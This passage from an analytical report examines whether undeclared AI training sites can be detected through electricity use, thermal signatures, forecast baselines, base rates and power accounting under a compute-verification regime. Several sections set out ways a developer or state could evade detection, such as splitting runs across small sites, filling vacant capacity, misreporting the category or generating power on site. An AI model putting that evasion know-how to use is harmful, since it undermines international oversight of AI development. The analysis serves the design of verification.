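A 10 MW site looks much the same whichever chips it holds, so the amount of computing that can go undetected grows as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's projections imply that Google Omaha will add 705,000 H100-equivalents on 158 MW by the third quarter of 2028, if its older chips stay in place. That is about 0.22 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with an average of 1.2 kW now.

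At 0.22 kW each, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 2.2 MW, which is in the range where Clymer's program missed every site. A 10 MW site could hold about 45,000. These figures are less certain than those for the current site because they depend on chips that Google has not installed yet.

A country with less efficient chips would have more power use to hide for the same amount of computing. At the 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent estimated for Huawei's Horinger campus, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 21 MW.

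Better training methods also reduce the size of site that an observer has to worry about. Rahman cites an estimate that each year developers need about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same result. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 11,000 in two years. Rahman assumes a slower improvement of 50 percent a year under an international agreement that restricted AI research, which would bring the number down to about 44,000 over the same two years.

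### Training spread over several sites

Companies may spread training over several data centers because no single place has enough power. Rahman describes an earlier study by Sevilla and Troynikov of 23 connected sites drawing 10 GW in total. The sites would average more than 400 MW each, so spreading the work this way would not hide it. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected companies to mostly keep each training run at one site for the next two years, because the largest sites were growing fast enough.

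Smaller sites are a more serious problem for detection. Rahman calculates that a developer could split a very large training run among sites too small to stand out by their heat or power, though this would cost more than using one large site. This is still mostly a projection. The largest published run of the kind Rahman studied used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4, and the main efficiency factors in Rahman's model come from even smaller experiments.

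Splitting the work also creates risks for the developer. It is less efficient, so it takes more chips, which makes chip tracking a stronger countermeasure. It also makes discovery more likely. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10 percent chance of being found, the chance of at least one being found would be 88 percent. But a regulator that found one might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger training run, and would still have to find the other 19.

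## Can the signatures tell an unusual buildup from normal growth?

A growing economy adds power lines, cooling equipment and heat every year, so an observer has to decide how much of the increase is unusual. One year's growth in China's electricity use could supply 56 one-gigawatt data centers, so one extra data center would not stand out in the national total. It would stand out more in the total for a single state or province, or for one industry. Observers are more likely to notice it if they can compare two records of the same site, such as the chips its owner declares and the power it draws.

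### A gigawatt against a year's growth

China used 10,368.2 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). That was 5 percent more than in 2024, an increase of about 494 TWh, or 56 GW of continuous load. A site drawing a steady gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year, which is 1.8 percent of the increase and less than 0.1 percent of the total. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) gives the total as 10.4 trillion kWh (10,400 TWh), and the rounding difference is more than three such sites use in a year.

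The table repeats the calculation for smaller totals. The US figures are the Energy Information Administration's November 2026 forecast, as reported in 吳's Taiwanese news article *AI數據中心需求飆升 美國電力消費估2027年再創新高* (2026). The article misplaces a decimal point, so its printed totals are ten times too low. The Texas figures are approximate and cover ERCOT's grid. The last row comes from Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026).

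| Total | Electricity use | Growth on a year earlier | As continuous load | Share taken by a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 10,368 TWh | 494 TWh | 56 GW | 1.8% |
| United States, 2026 (forecast) | 4,306 TWh | 90 TWh | 10 GW | 10% |
| Texas, 2025 | About 480 TWh | About 23 TWh | 2.6 GW | 38% |
| Internet data services in China, first half of 2026 | 49 TWh | 15 TWh | 3.5 GW | 29% |

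A gigawatt of new demand would be easy to miss in China's total electricity use, but it would stand out in Texas, where it would account for more than a third of the year's growth. It would also stand out in China's figures for internet data services, but only if the owner reported it in that category. Someone hiding a data center would presumably register it as a factory or a military base, or generate the power on site, which might keep it out of the statistics entirely.

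Growth in national electricity use has many causes, and computing is one of the smaller ones, so an analyst who attributed a jump in the total to AI would overlook larger causes. Services and households accounted for about half of China's increase in 2025, according to CGTN's *China's power consumption hits record 10.4 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026). An official of the China Electricity Council, an industry body, also credited long spells of hot weather. In the first half of 2026, electric vehicle charging used 81 TWh, up 56.9 percent from a year earlier. That increase of about 29 TWh was twice the increase from data services.

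Weather can also change power demand enough from one day to the next to hide a new site. Chu (2026) reports in *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity* that China's peak load rose from 1,518 GW on 10 July 2026 to 1,551 GW four days later. That 33 GW increase is about what 33 one-gigawatt sites would add if they started up together.

Chinese officials expect national electricity consumption to rise by around 600 TWh, or 68 GW of continuous load, each year from 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026). China also aims to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity over those years, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026). A new 1 GW power station would be one three-hundredth of an average year's additions, so new power stations would give little warning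 of an unusual buildup either.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

One way to define normal growth is as a forecast with a margin of error. The observer calculates

surplus = observed use − forecast use

and treats the surplus as an unusual buildup only if it is clearly larger than the errors forecasters usually make.

Suppose forecasts of a country's total electricity use have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 percent, and an observer raises an alarm when actual use exceeds the forecast by twice that. False alarms would then occur about one year in 40. The threshold would be 86 TWh for the US, or nearly 10 GW of undeclared load, and 207 TWh for China, or 24 GW. To detect a single undeclared gigawatt in China this way, forecasters would need a typical error of about 0.04 percent.

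American forecasts are far less accurate than that, even for a year already under way. In April 2026 the agency expected the country to use 4,244 TWh that year, according to Reuters' *US Power Use to Beat Record Highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). By November it expected 4,306 TWh, 1.5 percent more. The table shows how the expected growth changed. The August figures come from Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026) and the October figures from Folha de S.Paulo's *Consumo de energia nos EUA deve bater recordes em 2026 e 2027* (2026).

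| Forecast made in | Use in 2026 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 4,244 TWh | 49 TWh | 137 TWh |
| August 2026 | 4,268 TWh | 73 TWh | 123 TWh |
| October 2026 | 4,288 TWh | 93 TWh | 68 TWh |
| November 2026 | 4,306 TWh | 90 TWh | 64 TWh |

An observer who took EIA's April forecast as the baseline would have found a surplus of 62 TWh by November, equal to the annual use of seven one-gigawatt sites. A third of that surplus came from EIA raising its figure for 2025 from 4,195 to 4,216 TWh, not from any change in 2026. Weather could explain some of the rest. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) mentions a winter storm and a hotter summer than average, both of which raise electricity use without new construction.

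Policy can also change the forecasts. In August the agency lowered its forecast for Texas slightly because Governor Abbott had announced a pause on new data center development. If companies in Texas had kept building at the pace they had planned, they would have exceeded the new baseline.

EIA also modeled a scenario in which demand grows faster than it expected in February 2026. Gas and coal plants would then have to produce about 125 TWh more in 2027 than in the main forecast, which is equivalent to about 14 GW of continuous load. EIA therefore already considers extra load of this size possible without any secret program.

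Forecasts of data center electricity demand have been both too high and too low. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that American data centers, which had used about 61 TWh in 2006, could use more than 100 TWh in 2011 if trends continued. They used less than 70 TWh, largely because operators improved cooling and ran more work on each server. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast 73 TWh for 2020, but it later estimated that data centers had passed that figure by 2018 and reached 176 TWh in 2023.

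The International Energy Agency allowed for such surprises with a wide range. In January 2024 it projected that the world's data centers and cryptocurrency mines would use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026. The difference equals 49 GW of continuous load. The range reflects real uncertainty, but anyone who used it as a baseline would have to accept a very large amount of building as normal.

### When the forecast is too high

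A forecast of normal growth causes false alarms if it is too low and can hide a real buildup if it is too high, because growth from undeclared sites then falls within the forecast.

EIA expected demand on ERCOT's grid in Texas to grow by an average of 11 percent a year in 2025 and 2026, but later reported growth of about 5 percent in the first nine months of 2025. The grid used roughly 460 TWh in 2024, so if that gap lasted a full year, it would amount to about 28 TWh. Three secret gigawatt sites could have run all year without taking demand above the forecast.

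Peak demand is also consistent with slower growth than the agency expected. ERCOT's weekly average peaks did not pass a 2023 record until late July 2026, according to *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026). This evidence is weaker because peaks depend heavily on the weather and some large customers cut their use when the grid is under strain, so annual consumption can grow faster than the peaks.

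ERCOT now expects demand to double in six years, or grow about 12 percent a year (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). If annual consumption instead kept growing at 5 percent from about 480 TWh, it would be about 320 TWh below the doubled figure in the sixth year, a gap equal to 36 GW of continuous load. Developers ask for far more power than they will use, so a forecast that relies heavily on their requests is likely to exceed actual demand in this way.

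A new site is not always easier to detect in a single state's data than in a whole country's. It accounts for a larger share of the state's growth, but state forecasts are usually less accurate because a few large projects can change the result and errors have less chance to cancel out. Narrowing the search to a state helps only if it increases the site's share of demand by more than it increases the forecast's percentage error.

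### Electricity and GDP

Observers can also estimate normal electricity use from the growth of the economy. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who was then the Communist Party chief of Liaoning province and later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that he judged the local economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. He considered the official GDP figures "man-made". *The Economist* later turned his remark into an index. One common version is

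index = 0.40 × growth in electricity use + 0.35 × growth in bank lending + 0.25 × growth in rail freight.

The index uses electricity to check GDP. Someone looking for a buildup would instead use GDP to predict electricity use, then ask what any excess was used for. Both calculations require a stable relationship between GDP and electricity use.

In China, the relationship between electricity use and GDP has varied a great deal. In 2015, electricity use grew by only 0.5 percent, while official GDP grew by 6.9 percent. Steel and cement production, which uses a lot of power, was shrinking that year while services expanded, so electricity use would have lagged behind GDP even if the official figure were accurate. Some analysts instead took the gap as a sign that the government was exaggerating growth.

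The ratio can shift in calmer years too. Chinese electricity use grew by 6.8 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025, though official GDP growth was about 5 percent in both years. Assuming the 2024 ratio would continue would have overestimated 2025 use by about 178 TWh. That error equals 20 GW of average demand, enough to hide several of the world's largest data centers.

American electricity demand barely changed between 2005 and 2020, while the economy grew by about a quarter. The Energy Information Administration expects the relationship between the two to change again in 2027. Its October outlook forecasts that GDP growth will rise from 2.1 percent in 2026 to 2.6 percent in 2027. The agency expects growth in electricity use to slow from 2.2 to 1.6 percent over the same period, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). If it had kept the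 ratio of electricity growth to GDP growth at its 2026 level, its forecast for 2027 electricity use would have been about 48 TWh higher, an average of 5.5 GW.

Electricity use, like lights at night, is much better for comparing the sizes of economies than for explaining one year's growth. GDP could help an observer notice that a small country had suddenly started using a third more power, but it could not reveal a few undeclared gigawatts in a large country.

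### How much capacity is already there?

To measure growth in computing, an observer also needs to know the starting point. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. If the estimates ran from 4 GW to 60 GW, for example, one new gigawatt would be a 25 percent increase on the lowest estimate and less than 2 percent on the highest.

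Everlyn and colleagues counted more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators, with a total capacity of just over 24 GW. Electricity statistics offer a rough check. Internet data services in China used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, an average of 11.4 GW, or a little under half of that capacity. That share is plausible, since China has many vacant data centers and American operators also use only about half of the capacity they request. The official category may leave out data centers run by banks, telephone companies or the military, so the statistics cannot confirm the 24 GW figure, but they make estimates far below 11 GW hard to believe.

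The vacant space also makes an unusual buildup harder to detect. If a quarter of the 24 GW stood empty, companies could install 6 GW of computers without putting up a building, so satellite images would show little construction. An observer would have to notice new cooling equipment or a rise in electricity use, and that rise would look much like ordinary tenants moving in.

Chinese companies do some of their computing abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese technology companies to double the data center capacity they lease abroad between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW. Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud companies. The electricity for both appears in other countries' totals, so even a perfect count of sites in China would understate the computing Chinese companies can use.

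The world total is similarly uncertain. Epoch AI's list covers between 30 and 79 percent of working AI computing capacity, so the unlisted capacity could range from about a quarter of the listed amount to 2.3 times that amount. Changes in the list are also a poor measure of growth. It gained 21 sites between August and December 2026, partly because analysts found or added sites that already existed. The list mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and its minimum size for sites is lower outside the US.

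Observing many factories directly would give a better idea of what ordinary growth looks like. *Tracking the Industrial Growth of Modern China with High-Resolution Panchromatic Imagery* (Brewer, 2022) examined 419 factories, power stations and ports in 2,078 satellite images taken between 2002 and 2021. A computer model estimated the area that buildings covered in each image. The estimated area grew at every site, by an average of 4,084 square meters, so flagging any site that had expanded since its first image would have meant flagging all 419.

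The unanimous result is suspicious, however, because the model's average error was about 21,000 square meters, five times the average growth it measured. With errors that large, some sites should have appeared to shrink even if all of them were growing. The hand-traced images Brewer used as a check showed a smaller average area in later years, but they came from different sites, so they can't confirm or refute the result. The study is stronger evidence that ordinary growth is hard to measure than that every Chinese factory expanded.

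### One site among 10,000

Suppose one site among 10,000 is a secret data center, and a test detects such a site 95 percent of the time but also flags 1 percent of ordinary sites. On average it will flag 0.95 secret sites and 100 ordinary ones. The chance that any flagged site is the secret one is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.9 percent.

The test is still useful because it cuts 10,000 places down to about 100, few enough that an intelligence agency might be able to study each one closely. But a government that accused the owner of a flagged site on this evidence alone would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

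A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it is equally accurate, it will leave an average of one of the 100 false alarms and still flag the secret site 95 percent of the time. A site that both tests flag then has a 47 percent chance of being the secret site. With a third such test, a site that all three flag would have a 99 percent chance.

Most of the signatures in the earlier sections are not independent in this way. A level electricity load, a row of chillers, a warm roof and a large substation all result from using a lot of power around the clock. A cold store that looks suspicious on its electricity meter will probably also look suspicious in a thermal image, because the power the meter records leaves the building as heat. The thermal image mostly confirms the power use the observer already knew about.

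In the table, the benefit of the second test disappears quickly when that test repeats the first one's errors. The second test still detects the secret site 95 percent of the time.

| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | Ordinary sites still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the secret one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 | 47% |
| 10% | 10 | 8% |
| 50% | 50 | 1.8% |
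| 100% | 100 | 0.9% |

If the second test repeats half of the first test's mistakes, a site flagged by both has a one in 56 chance of being an unusual buildup. An analyst who assumed the tests were independent would put that chance at about even. Nobody has published the true overlap between signatures such as thermal images and electricity records for a large sample of ordinary buildings. Until someone measures it, agreement between two signatures of power use should be treated as much weaker evidence than it seems.

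The example also favors the tests by assuming that a secret site exists. If the chance of that were only one in ten, a site that two independent tests flagged would have an 8 percent chance of being the secret site, not 47 percent. The 95 percent detection rate would also fall if the owner hid the cooling equipment or split the computers among several buildings. Both tests might then miss the site together, for the same reason they tend to raise false alarms together.

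### Amount and purpose

An observer who found a large, genuine surplus of power use would still not know what the power was for. Scher and Thiergart, who doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from others, cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but banking, video and ordinary business software still need a great deal of computing.

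This adds to their case for tracking chips instead. A rule that made countries declare every data center above 5 MW would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, most of which had no AI chips when they wrote. Some of these sites would run classified government networks, and few governments would let foreign inspectors into those.

A data center's purpose can also change without any growth. A company could stop serving customers and use the same chips to train a new model. The building, the chillers and the average power draw might hardly change, so an observer looking for an unusual increase in electricity use would miss the switch. An instrument at the substation might still record the regular power swings of a training run.

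A rival could also gain a decisive capability through building that everyone expected, which a test for unusual growth would not detect. By the definition used here, growth that follows declared plans is normal, however large it is. Everlyn and colleagues count about 20 GW of Chinese data centers with delivery dates and another 30 GW that companies have announced. If all of it opened on schedule, China's capacity would triple without exceeding the baseline.

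### Comparing two records of one site

Growth is weak evidence of an unusual buildup because it has many ordinary causes. An observer can rule out most of them by comparing two records of the same site. For example, an economic boom might explain a province's rising electricity use, but not why a building declared as a furniture warehouse needs 30 MW.

Scher and Thiergart describe one such comparison, which they call power accounting. Inspectors calculate how much power a data center should need for the chips its owner has declared, then compare it with the measured draw. Suppose the owner declares 20,000 H100s. If each needs 1.2 to 1.5 kW, including its share of the servers and network, and the PUE is 1.2, the site should draw 29 to 36 MW at full load. A reading of 60 MW would leave at least 24 MW unexplained, enough for about 13,000 more chips.

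A reading of 36 MW would raise no suspicion, but the site could have 25,000 chips if each needed only 1.2 kW. The owner could hide 5,000 chips this way because the power use of the declared ones is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart worry about clusters of that size because twenty of them might train a model together. Each cluster would need about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes.

Power accounting works worst at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary processors, because inspectors would have to know how much of each was running. Idle equipment makes it even less reliable, because undeclared chips can run during the hours when declared ones are doing little, without raising the site's peak power use.

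A power supply with no known customer is another informative mismatch. Reeves identified the Soviet atomic sites partly because large substations stood where no nearby city needed them. Today an analyst could ask what a company at the end of a new 100 MW line sells, and whether its deliveries, staff and tax records fit the answer. This business evidence depends much less on power use than a thermal image does, so it is more likely to correct errors in a test based on heat or load.

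Suppose that 90 percent of the 100 ordinary sites that raised false alarms have a business that explains their electricity use, and that half of secret data centers have a convincing cover story. Checking the businesses would leave only about 10 ordinary sites and raise the chance that a remaining site was the secret one from 0.9 to 4.5 percent. A much more sensitive second test that repeated half of the first one's mistakes would raise it to only 1.8 percent. However, the business check would wrongly clear half of the secret sites.

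A missing customer suggests an unusual buildup only if no business accounts for the demand, though, and an unnamed tenant may still be an ordinary business. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity, rents nearly all of it and doesn't publish the accounts that listed companies must file. Many ordinary data centers in China therefore have a tenant that outsiders can't identify.

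The comparison also works much better for a single power line than for a country. Yew and Wen report that China generated 10,600 TWh in 2025, about 230 TWh more than it officially consumed. Rounding and differences in what the two totals include are far more likely to explain that gap, equivalent to 26 GW of continuous power, than unrecorded use.

All these comparisons require records from someone other than the owner. In a country that publishes permits and lets utilities share their readings, an observer may have several such records. A government running a secret program can supply a false customer, withhold the meter readings or bypass the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts. A state that powered a hidden site this way would leave no utility bill, though it would still have to get rid of the heat.
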